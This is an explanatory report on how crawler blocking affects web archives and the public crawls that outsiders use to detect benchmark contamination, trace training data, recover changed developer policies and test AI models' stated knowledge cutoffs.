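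### Keeping a copy when a publisher refuses

The Archive first responded by making copying harder. Its rate limits count the requests from each internet address and return an error when there are too many. This stops simple bots, but large scrapers can spread their requests over thousands of addresses. In a comment on Masnick's article, a website administrator wrote that AI crawlers had got around every block by moving to cloud services, commercial proxies and home internet connections.

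The same limits can block innocent people, because everyone in an office or on the same virtual private network may share one address. Tighter limits reassure publishers partly because they restrict use of the archive, which also makes it worse for historians. According to Sakis, one reader was blocked just for moving the mouse across the Wayback Machine's calendar, because each date it passed over sent a separate request. In February 2026, a commenter on Techdirt complained that new restrictions cut off access after two articles and made serious research impossible.

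Rate limits give a publisher a reason to unblock an archive's crawler, but the crawler saves none of the publisher's pages while the block is in place.

Talks with publishers also depend on consent. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Archive was talking with many of them. The Guardian worked directly with the Archive on its restrictions, and they agreed on a compromise that still lets the crawler save articles. This is much better for future historians than the Times's hard block, although a reader who wants an article now may notice little difference.

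The administrator who commented on Masnick's article suggested making such a compromise explicit. Publishers would give the Archive a private feed of everything they publish, and the Archive would keep it closed for an agreed period. The administrator had made similar arrangements with individual scholars. An embargo of, for example, twenty years would protect most of the commercial value of the news while preserving the record. Publishers would still have to trust the Archive's security, and any of them could decline.

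Newsrooms can also keep their own archives. In December 2025 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, announced a joint programme with the Internet Archive to train local news outlets in preserving their work. A newspaper can keep its own archive even if it blocks all outside crawlers, so this is probably the most practical measure for small papers that block the Internet Archive because their parent company told them to.

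But a publisher's own archive can disappear with the publisher, and it can't settle a dispute about what the publisher once printed. As Fortune points out, a third party's record is harder to corrupt.

Sakis recommends ArchiveBox, free software that saves pages on the user's own computer. It can save an article that the Wayback Machine can't get, as long as the user's computer can open it. But a private archive, Sakis writes, proves to nobody but its owner how a page once looked. Another commenter on Techdirt said that the record of many sites now depends on archive.today, a service that ignores exclusion requests and works around paywalls. The commenter added that nobody knows for certain who runs it and that it could vanish at any moment. If publishers' blocks drive readers there, those readers will be relying on an anonymous operator instead of a library that answers its email.

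Legal deposit is the only one of these responses designed to work without the publisher's agreement. Under this old rule, publishers must give certain libraries a copy of what they publish. Britain extended the rule to websites in 2013, so its deposit libraries can copy UK sites without asking permission and can require publishers to supply a password for paywalled pages. The Guardian can filter its articles out of the Wayback Machine, but it has no similar right to keep them from the British Library.

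In return, the law restricts access. The British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026) explains that anyone can search the collection online, but most of the sites can be viewed only in a deposit library's reading room. This restriction makes the archive nearly useless to an AI company that wants millions of pages, and of little use to a reporter in another country.

Legal deposit also has risks unrelated to publishers. A cyberattack on the British Library in 2023 took the UK Web Archive offline, and it reopened only on 26 October 2026. For now, readers can search only material from before December 2022, which excludes the years in which publishers began blocking AI crawlers. The six legal deposit libraries are still restoring and indexing later material, and three of them had not yet reopened the service to their readers when the reopening was announced.

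Britain's rules apply to British publications, however, and 93 percent of the sites in Deck and Tameez's May count are American. The United States has no general requirement to preserve what appears on the web, so if a local paper in Iowa blocks the Internet Archive and keeps no archive of its own, no national library is obliged to save its pages.

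## How public crawls are used to test for benchmark contamination

Public copies of the web also let outsiders check the scores that developers report for their models. Most of those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and many of them are on the web. If a developer's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, the benchmark is contaminated, and the model may be answering from memory.

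Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of maths problems it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems, it gets those 100 right and 540 of the other 900, for a score of 64 percent. It would still solve only 60 percent of new problems.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured under controlled conditions how much a model's score rises when it has been trained on the answers. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each, and chose the correct answers so that nobody could work them out from the tasks. Singh then trained pairs of add-on modules for two models, so that one module in each pair had seen a task's answer and the other had not. Without the answer, the models scored about 25 percent, which is chance. With it, they scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, and nearly all of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The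 size of the gain doesn't transfer to real benchmarks, because Singh repeated each answer many times in training and then reduced the modules' influence to less than half.

### From a question to a match

The usual test is to search the training corpus for the benchmark's questions. Most developers keep their corpus secret, so outsiders search a public substitute such as Common Crawl. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, do this in four steps:

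1. They cut a question into overlapping strings of 50 characters.
2. They search the corpus for exact copies of each string.
3. They work out what share of the strings appears at least once. Below 20 percent they call the question clean, and from 80 percent they call it dirty. Anything between is suspicious.
4. They report the share of the benchmark's questions that are dirty.

If a question yields 20 strings and the corpus contains 17 of them, the share is 85 percent and the question counts as dirty. A lower threshold would catch questions that a web page quotes only in part, but it would also flag questions that share only a stock phrase with a page.

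Xu, Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty questions by what the matching page contained. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection of Common Crawl pages up to 2022, 82.6 percent of the dirty questions appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 10.9 percent appeared without an answer. About 1 percent were false matches, usually very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated dialogue.

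### How the index works

A program that read 83 terabytes of text at a gigabyte per second would need almost a day to look for a single string. An index avoids this by sorting the text in advance. Infini-gram mini uses a kind called an FM-index, which is easiest to see on a very short text, the word "banana". The software lists every position in the text, sorts the positions alphabetically by what follows, and notes the letter just before each one:

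| Row | Text from this position to the end | Letter just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | a |
| 2 | a | n |
| 3 | ana | n |
| 4 | anana | b |
| 5 | banana | (start) |
| 6 | na | a |
| 7 | nana | a |

To find "ana", the software works backwards from the last letter. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a". In two of those rows the letter just before is "n", so "na" occurs twice, and rows 6 and 7 begin with it. In both of those rows the letter just before is "a", so "ana" also occurs twice. A 50-character string takes 50 such steps, however large the corpus.

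The index needs only the last column and running counts of its letters. That column compresses well because similar passages tend to have the same letter before them. The whole index is 44 percent the size of the text and can replace it. With earlier methods, storing an index of the whole internet would cost about $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes in 99 days on one large computer.

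Reading is slow because the text is compressed and the software has to rebuild a page letter by letter, which takes 4.5 seconds for 3,000 characters of DCLM-baseline. The software also finds only exact copies, so it misses a copy with even one changed capital letter.

### Large swings from one crawl to the next

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the results for each corpus and crawl. Common Crawl numbers its crawls by year and week. These are the percentages of dirty questions for five benchmarks:

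| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | 2025-05 | 2025-08 | 2025-18 | 2025-21 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 28.4 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

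The GSM8K figure rose from 0.7 to 74.2 percent and then fell to 7.3 within about two months, although the benchmark hadn't changed. Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site's pages, so it probably picked up one or a few pages that hold most of the dataset and missed them the next time. A researcher who had indexed only crawl 2025-18 would have called GSM8K clean. If the site with those pages had disallowed CCBot, nobody would have seen the 74.2 percent that is now the published paper's headline figure.

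### Comparing scores on matched and unmatched questions

A match shows that a question was available to train on, but not that it raised a model's score. To estimate the effect, researchers compare a model's accuracy on matched and unmatched questions. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) did this in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, before anyone could search so much text directly. They joined each question and its correct answer into one sentence, searched for it with Bing, and checked whether Common Crawl had saved the page during the period when the developer probably gathered its data. They allowed small differences in wording. The searches cost about $900.

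Matches ranged from 1.1 percent of questions in WinoGrande, whose makers wrote it from scratch, to 45.8 percent in C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The effect on accuracy was just as uneven:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, unmatched | Accuracy, matched with answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B, C-Eval | 67.2% | 81.2% | +14.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, HellaSwag | 77.3% | 84.6% | +7.3 |
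| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 67.6% | 70.9% | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.3% | −2.1 |

These differences are an imperfect measure of score inflation, because questions that many websites repeat may be easier or may concern topics the model knows from other pages. Contamination does not easily explain Mistral's lower score on matched questions.

The results can be checked against Meta's own search of Llama 2's training data, which is rarely possible for an outside test. Meta flagged 8.4 percent of HellaSwag as contaminated, and Li and colleagues flagged 8.3 percent without seeing that data. For MMLU, the figures were 11 and 8.7 percent. This is good evidence that a public crawl could substitute for a private corpus, though similar totals don't prove that both searches flagged the same questions. The pages dated from 2017 to 2020, before sites began to block AI crawlers, so the agreement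 doesn't show how well a public crawl substitutes for a corpus that a developer collects today.

The matching method also affects the measured contamination rate. Li and colleagues found matches for 12.4 percent of HellaSwag in pages from 2020 to 2023, while Infini-gram mini finds at most 0.1 percent in any of its eight corpora. Infini-gram mini's stricter matching probably explains much of the gap, since the two searches agree fairly well on MMLU.

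### Reworded questions

Developers run similar searches to clean their own data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for eight-token sequences that appear in both the data and the benchmarks. The developers then removed matching documents for the 18 benchmarks they report. They found little contamination but caution that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

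Reworded test questions may be common in training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for text that matched test questions in meaning. They used software to find the closest matches, then had a language model judge them. They found at least one reworded duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

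Some of these duplicates are hard to call contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, an ordinary exercise in a programming course. A model that learned it from a textbook has learned something useful, even if the benchmark overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated the effect of contamination on scores. When they mixed reworded questions from the reasoning benchmark MuSR into training text at a rate of 4 in 10,000, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. They had measured that rate on different benchmarks and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The result shows that contamination at a realistic rate can raise scores, but it does not establish that MuSR scores are inflated today.

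The same search turned up exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in a dataset for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. A search of Common Crawl could easily have missed these copies because they were in a training file rather than on an ordinary web page. Outsiders were able to find them because Olmo's developers publish their data.

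### Tests that need no corpus

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts a text better if that text was in its training data. Simple text is easy to predict anyway, so one method, called Zlib, divides the model's prediction error on a text by the text's size after ordinary file compression.

Researchers grade these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, and the best averaged 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text, so contamination may be easier to find in maths benchmarks. But when the texts from inside and outside the training data also differed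 in other ways, some methods' AUC changed by as much as 0.42.

Some of the early success at detecting whether a model had seen a text came from differences between the seen and unseen texts themselves. A popular test set used old Wikipedia articles as the seen texts and new ones as the unseen texts. A simple word-counting program identified 94.7 percent of the old articles without using the model, while mislabelling 5 percent of the new ones as old. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by drawing both groups from the same shuffled corpus. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six methods it tested did significantly better than guessing.

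A stronger method involves training many extra models for comparison, which takes much more compute. Even this method's AUC stays below 0.7 under typical training conditions, according to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025).

Researchers also need open corpora to calibrate membership inference methods. Shi and colleagues had to search OLMo 2's full training data to confirm that their "unseen" texts were not in it. Without published training data, researchers could not tell whether a method that works in theory also works on a real model.

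An auditor can also ask a model to recite the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models about each of 500 software problems, using up to 15 turns to elicit details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because the grading rejects correct answers to many of the problems.

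SWE-bench is the clearest case of a search of public crawls missing contamination. Infini-gram mini found at most 0.2 percent of the benchmark, or one problem in 500, in any corpus, yet every model OpenAI tested had learned some of the problems. The problems come from public software projects on GitHub, which AI developers can collect without Common Crawl. A model can also learn a fix from the corrected code without training on the problem's description, and a search for the description wouldn't detect that.

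A recitation test can miss contamination, while a corpus search with many accidental matches can suggest contamination where there is none. A model that recites an official solution word for word was almost certainly trained on it, but training on the solution may also help a model that can't recite it.

Newly written questions avoid contamination for a while. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding recent questions, and Infini-gram mini finds no contaminated LiveCodeBench questions in any of its corpora. It also finds none from the AIME 2024 competition in the older corpora, but by spring 2025 a single crawl contained 12 of that competition's 30 questions.

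If an old model does worse on new questions, that doesn't by itself show that its old score was inflated, because the new questions may be harder. Privately written questions stay uncontaminated longer, though OpenAI describes them as resource-intensive to produce. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can enter training indirectly, for example when a developer trains a model on another model's output.

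### What a failed search is worth

When a search finds no match, the conclusion depends on coverage, meaning the share of the pages a developer could have used that the index also holds. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance, before any search, that a model trained on a given question. Suppose also that there are no false matches, and that pages with test questions are as likely as any others to be in the index. For 1,000 such questions, the results are:

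| Coverage | Trained on and found | Trained on but missed | Not trained on | Chance that the model trained on an unmatched question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 700 | 30 / 730 = 4.1% |
| 60% | 180 | 120 | 700 | 120 / 820 = 14.6% |
| 30% | 90 | 210 | 700 | 210 / 910 = 23.1% |

If p is the chance before the search and c is the coverage, the general formula is:

```
chance after finding no match = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)
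```

The fraction is the share of all questions that the model trained on but the search missed, divided by the share of all questions for which the search found no match.

Lower coverage also makes a benchmark look less contaminated than it is. For the same model, the auditor reports that 27 percent of the questions are contaminated at 90 percent coverage, but only 18 percent at 60 percent coverage.

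Incomplete coverage has less effect on the comparison of average scores. If training on a question raises accuracy by 10 points, the unmatched questions that the model trained on raise the supposedly clean score by 0.4 points at 90 percent coverage and by 1.5 points at 60 percent. An auditor could accept that error when comparing averages, but not when judging whether the model trained on a particular question.

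Even 60 percent coverage compares well with membership inference. For a method with an AUC of 0.68, a verdict of "unseen" lowers the 30 percent chance that the model saw the text only to about 20 percent. This assumes that the scores for seen and unseen texts follow two bell curves of equal width and that the auditor sets the cutoff halfway between them.

An auditor is more likely to find a question that also appears on other sites. If a question is on three pages, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of being in the index, the search misses all three 6.4 percent of the time. The chance that the model trained on an unmatched question then falls below 3 percent. But the pages' chances of being indexed may not be independent, since homework sites with the same business model may all block the same crawlers.

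The assumption of no false matches is also generous. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe how the Apertus team applied later opt-outs to every crawl since 2013. A question on a site that has since opted out can therefore be in an old crawl without being in Apertus's training data.

### When blocking lowers coverage

Blocking lowers coverage only if the developer has a page that the index lacks. If a site disallows both CCBot and a developer's crawler, and both obey from the start, its pages are missing from the training data as well as the index, so coverage doesn't change. Coverage falls if the site disallows CCBot but admits a developer that pays, or if the developer's crawler ignores the rules. It also falls when a developer licenses text that was never on the open web.

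A search of public crawls that finds no benchmark text is therefore least reliable for developers that ignore opt-outs or have the most licensing deals. It is more reliable for a developer that trains only on Common Crawl, but an outside check is less necessary if that developer also says which crawls it used.

Crawler blocking should hinder contamination tests less for old benchmarks than for new ones, because pages that Common Crawl saved before a site blocked its crawler, CCBot, remain searchable. MMLU dates from 2020, so people had years to copy its questions onto open websites. A question that first appears in 2026 on a site that disallows CCBot may never enter a public crawl.

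No one knows the coverage for any large developer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 percent of popular sites disallow CCBot, but this doesn't mean that coverage is 90.5 percent, because sites differ in size, Common Crawl takes only some pages from the sites that allow it, and developers also lack many of the blocked pages.

### Blocking can also keep test questions out of training data

A site that hosts test questions can disallow training crawlers, and a developer that obeys won't collect the questions there. This lowers p, the chance before any search that the model trained on a given question. If blocking also reduced the public crawl's coverage from 90 to 60 percent, p would have to fall from 30 to about 10 percent for a failed search to leave the same chance of contamination as before.

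Li and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether excluding websites could remove benchmark contamination. The HellaSwag matches were concentrated on a few websites, so excluding those might remove most of the matches. But the list of web addresses that MMLU's creators had published for developers to exclude covered only 1.5 percent of the contaminated cases. Excluding every page on the listed sites still covered only 21 percent, because the questions had by then spread to other sites.

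That experiment concerned pages that developers skip rather than sites that block crawlers, but copies on other sites would weaken both measures. Blocking probably works best when benchmark makers use it from the day they publish. OpenAI recommends going further and password-protecting the dataset. It also recommends that developers filter out any document containing a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark makers add so that training software can recognise their files.

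### Direct evidence and inference

Lawenda's Slovak sample provides the best direct evidence that blocking distorts the public record. Common Crawl's list of sites missed about a third of the opt-outs in that sample. Among sites that opt out by naming AI crawlers, the share that also block CCBot ranges from 18 percent in Hungary to 53 percent in Poland. These results show a bias in which sites Common Crawl records. Lawenda didn't search for benchmark questions, so the study doesn't measure how many contaminated questions an auditor now misses.

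The same survey suggests that blocking is not the largest gap in Common Crawl's coverage. Lists drawn only from its July to September 2026 crawls covered between 13.4 percent of registered domains in Germany and 23.7 percent in Slovakia. Many registered domains have no real website, but blocking can account for only a small part of the shortfall. SWE-bench shows that a search can miss contamination badly, but nobody has traced that failure to blocked crawlers. The claim that blocking has weakened contamination tests is still an inference from how the tests work. The inference is sound wherever a developer has pages that CCBot couldn't fetch, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

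Researchers could use existing crawls to measure part of the effect of crawler blocking on contamination searches. They could search a crawl from before 2023 for benchmark questions, delete the pages of every site that disallows CCBot today, and search again. The share of questions found in the first search but not in the second would show how much a similar search would lose now. Because matches tend to cluster on a few websites, the loss could be close to zero for one benchmark and nearly total for another.

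## How public records are used to check training data sources and developers' claims

Contamination tests involve searching public crawls for a few thousand benchmark questions. Outsiders also use those crawls, along with web archives, to find out which websites a model was trained on, whether a developer has changed its public statements, and what a site's owner permitted on a given date.

### Listing the sites in an open corpus

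The simplest check on training data is to count how much text each site supplied to a published corpus. Jesse Dodge and colleagues did this for C4 in 2021. The largest source was Google's patent search site, and Wikipedia and The New York Times were also near the top. Some of the patents were machine translations, so C4 already contained machine-generated text.

In 2023, the Washington Post analyzed C4, a dataset that Google and Meta had used to train models. The analysis ranked the Wayback Machine 187th among the sites in C4 and let site owners look up their own domains. It also found pages tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories, as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recount.

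The Times used the same kind of count in its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. It stated that nytimes.com was the largest proprietary source, with 100 million tokens, in a filtered English subset of a 2019 Common Crawl release, a description that fits C4. OpenAI had said that it trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, largely on filtered Common Crawl text, but it had never published that text, so the Times had to rely on a substitute.

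The count shows that Common Crawl had saved the articles and that Google's filter had kept them. OpenAI's filter probably kept them too, since a quality filter is unlikely to remove a large, well-edited newspaper, but the count doesn't prove it. Both sides can use the count, because the articles are in C4 but their 100 million tokens make up less than 0.1 percent of it.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

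Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that starts from a model's answer instead of a list of sites. It works with the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
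2. It retrieves documents that contain those stretches.
3. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing rare words with the query.

The first step is fast because software such as Infini-gram mini has sorted the text in advance. It can then find a phrase as a person might find a word in a dictionary, by opening at the middle and discarding half of what remains each time. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings.

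Word-for-word matching fails when a model changes small details. If a training document contains `total = price * count` and the model writes `sum = cost * n`, the two lines share only symbols that occur in millions of programs. In the code-tracing experiments, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high each ranked the true source. Paraphrased prose should be hard to trace for the same reason.

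A match also doesn't prove that the matching document influenced the answer. If an OLMo answer shares a sentence with a 2018 blog post, the post was in the training text, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Outsiders can't run such a trace on GPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret. They can still look for recitation, as in contamination tests, since a model that reproduces several paragraphs of an article without web access almost certainly trained on some copy of it. According to Fan and colleagues' summary of its lawsuit, the Times also made this argument, alleging that ChatGPT produced verbatim excerpts of its articles and attributed invented ones to the paper.

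A model's ability to recite a Times article doesn't reveal where the developer got it. Other sites republish Times articles, so a model could recite them even if its developer had obeyed the newspaper's opt-out. A public crawl may narrow down the source if, for example, the model repeats a misprint that appears in only one of the copies.

Outsiders can't tell from public records how many times a developer repeated a source in training, or what it filtered out. They also can't tell from a site's robots.txt whether a model trained on the site. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results on news and misinformation sites.

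### Old copies of developers' own pages

AI developers can rewrite their policies and documentation at any time, and the old version usually disappears from their sites. Tao, Pan and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to recover 74 past and current privacy policies from nine AI companies for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). They found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy, the first from February 2021, and 13 of Anthropic's. They then used software to pair each sentence with the most similar one in the next version, and identified 3,463 additions, deletions and rewordings.

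In one change they describe, companies replaced references to particular laws with broader phrases. Someone who reads only the current policy can't tell that the wording changed.

OpenAI had moved its policy to a new address, so the researchers had to search the archive's list of the site's pages for the old address. They discarded captures that had failed. An archive can date a change only approximately. If it saved the old wording on 3 March and the new wording on 20 March, the company could have made the edit on any day in between.

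*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) applies the same approach to 48 AI vendors' rules for outsiders who report security flaws. The researchers found 205 AI-related changes to those rules. They used change logs from the platforms that run such reporting schemes as well as Internet Archive copies.

On 9 December 2025, OpenAI rewrote its page of crawler instructions for site owners, and Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, noticed the change. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, the old page had offered "the following robots.txt tags" for all three of OpenAI's crawlers. The new one mentioned tags only for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, not ChatGPT-User.

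Search Engine Journal reports that, in one measurement, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. These visits contradicted OpenAI's documentation only if they happened before OpenAI changed it.

News accounts of such a change are a poor substitute for a dated copy of the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* showed the page with deleted words in red and new words in green. PPC Land quoted this comparison in plain text and appears to have mixed deleted and new words in its version of the old wording, which isn't a grammatical sentence. It concluded that a site could now block OAI-SearchBot without necessarily dropping out of ChatGPT's search features.

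OpenAI now tells site owners nearly the opposite, that sites which opt out "will not be shown in ChatGPT search answers", though they may still appear as plain links. OpenAI has edited the page since, as Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Crawlers Can Update Its User Agent String* (2026) reports, so its current wording doesn't show how it read in December, though a full archived copy from each day could. PPC Land took the old description from Search Engine Roundtable's comparison and doesn't mention an archived copy, so the privacy policies are the better example of using an archive to establish a change.

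Developers also stop publishing technical figures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its flagship model, but disclosed neither in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers could tell because they had published the company's earlier answers. Researchers could similarly use old benchmark tables to check whether a developer has revised a score or dropped an unflattering test.

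### Testing stated knowledge cutoffs

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little or no training text. Outsiders can test this by asking the model about dated events and finding when its answers get worse.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,713 questions about events reported by 11 news sites, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. An AI model drafted the questions, and the researchers kept only those whose answers nobody could have predicted. They then used software to look for dates at which a tested model's average score suddenly fell.

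*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on market data, economic statistics and analysts' research reports instead of news sites. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The measured date is the first month in which accuracy falls to its later, low level, so it marks the end of the decline.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured | Test by |
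|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
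| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The largest gap is for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Even its stated date is uncertain, because *Re-Search* (2026) gives June 2024 while Pęzik and colleagues give July. A dated copy of OpenAI's documentation could settle which is correct. Asking the model doesn't help, since it gave September 2021.

GPT-5.6 Sol's training data appears to extend four months past its stated cutoff, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues repeated their estimate on resampled questions, the middle 90 percent of the estimated dates ran from March to June 2026. March is about the date expected for a model whose training data ends in mid-February. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra stayed close to June, so the smaller gap between its stated and estimated cutoffs is better supported.

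A single date can also hide a long decline in accuracy. The measured date for Claude Haiku 5.5 matches the month Anthropic states, but the model's accuracy had started to fall eight months earlier, in October 2025. Some developers give more than one date. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. The measured date was February, though resampled estimates spanned nine months.

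*Dated Data* (2024) offers two reasons why a model's knowledge can be older than its cutoff. New Common Crawl releases contain many old pages, and developers' software often fails to remove near-duplicates of outdated text. If a corpus has one current copy of an article and twenty old ones, the model may learn the old version.

Blocking could also cause a model's knowledge of news to fade before its training text ends, if news sites shut out the developer's crawler while other sites stay open. GPT-OSS-120B's drop in September 2023 fits this explanation because it came just after news sites began to block GPTBot. But Claude Sonnet 4's first drop was in February 2023, before OpenAI had announced GPTBot, and Grok 3 kept its high scores on news questions until December 2024. Blocking therefore can't be the only cause of such drops, and it isn't enough to produce one in every model.

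*HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, treats the point where a model's recall collapses as "behavioral, not a corpus clock". Recall in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B collapsed exactly at the company's stated cutoff, but Pęzik and colleagues put the likely cutoff for Llama 3.1 at October 2023, two months earlier. Such tests can expose a large discrepancy, but they can't prove that a developer's stated cutoff is wrong by a month or two.

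Public records are most useful when a developer publishes little. DeepSeek has published a summary of its training content, a kind of document that EU law requires. The summary dates only some of the data used to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash, placing it no later than about May 2025. *Re-Search* cites an audit that estimated a date of July 2025 for the model as a whole.

### Reconstructing what site owners allowed

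Studies of consent depend on archives more than any other check does. Using old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 27 reputable sites that had explicitly allowed an AI crawler and later blocked it. For 26 of them the crawler was PerplexityBot, and they all blocked it in July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. This could be a single decision if the 26 sites belong to one newspaper chain, but in either case the archived files show when the sites reacted.

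Fan and colleagues read monthly copies from January 2016 to March 2025 for the sites that had lost the most pages to opt-outs. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, some of these sites were already blocking Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance.

Fan and colleagues had to leave out the Guardian, one of the most important sites, because its history was not accessible through the Archive's API. The Guardian's withdrawal from that API would explain this, but they don't give a cause, and the newspaper may have withdrawn later.

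Longpre and colleagues likewise excluded every site they could not retrieve from the Wayback Machine. They caution that gaps in the archive may also make them overcount the sites that lacked terms of service in earlier years, because they cannot tell whether a missing page never existed or was just never saved.

Missing sites can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. Suppose 50 of 100 newspapers bar AI crawlers, and 10 of those 50 are also missing from the archive. A researcher who drops the missing sites will find that 40 of 90, or 44 percent, bar AI crawlers, when the true share is 50 percent. Real studies probably undercount in the same way, since nearly all the news sites that barred the Archive in Deck and Tameez's January count also barred Common Crawl.

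Whether researchers can find archived copies of a site's robots.txt file can depend on how the site blocks the Archive. A crawler has to fetch robots.txt to read its rules, so a rule in that file needn't stop an archive from saving the file itself. But researchers may lose access to the file if the server refuses the Archive's requests or the site is excluded from the Wayback Machine. Common Crawl also publishes the robots.txt files that its crawler, CCBot, receives, though a server that blocks CCBot may withhold this file too.

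Researchers can protect future studies by collecting robots.txt files themselves, as Ben Welsh does for news sites, but they can't go back and collect the files from 2023.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Outsiders would need fewer of these reconstructions if developers described their training data, but most large developers don't. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models that spring. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

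The fall probably overstates how much companies have retreated. The researchers replaced 55 of the questions, made others stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But the scores for training data are very low by any standard:

| Question about training data | Result |
|---|---|
| How companies acquired it (12 questions) | 31% on average |
| Its size, languages, subjects, outside access and replicability (5 questions) | 15% on average; eight companies scored zero |
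| Total size disclosed | 5 of 13 companies |
| Sources of licensed data disclosed | 1 of 13 (IBM) |
| Overlap with benchmark questions disclosed | None |

IBM met every requirement in the table except the last. Without IBM, the second-row average falls to about 8 percent. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure, but IBM's score suggests that companies have a choice. IBM sells mainly to businesses, though, and may face less pressure than a company that newspapers are suing.

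Most of the missing information about training data has probably never been public, so searching harder probably wouldn't find it. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent look for public information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 questions, but at most one of those questions was about the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model.

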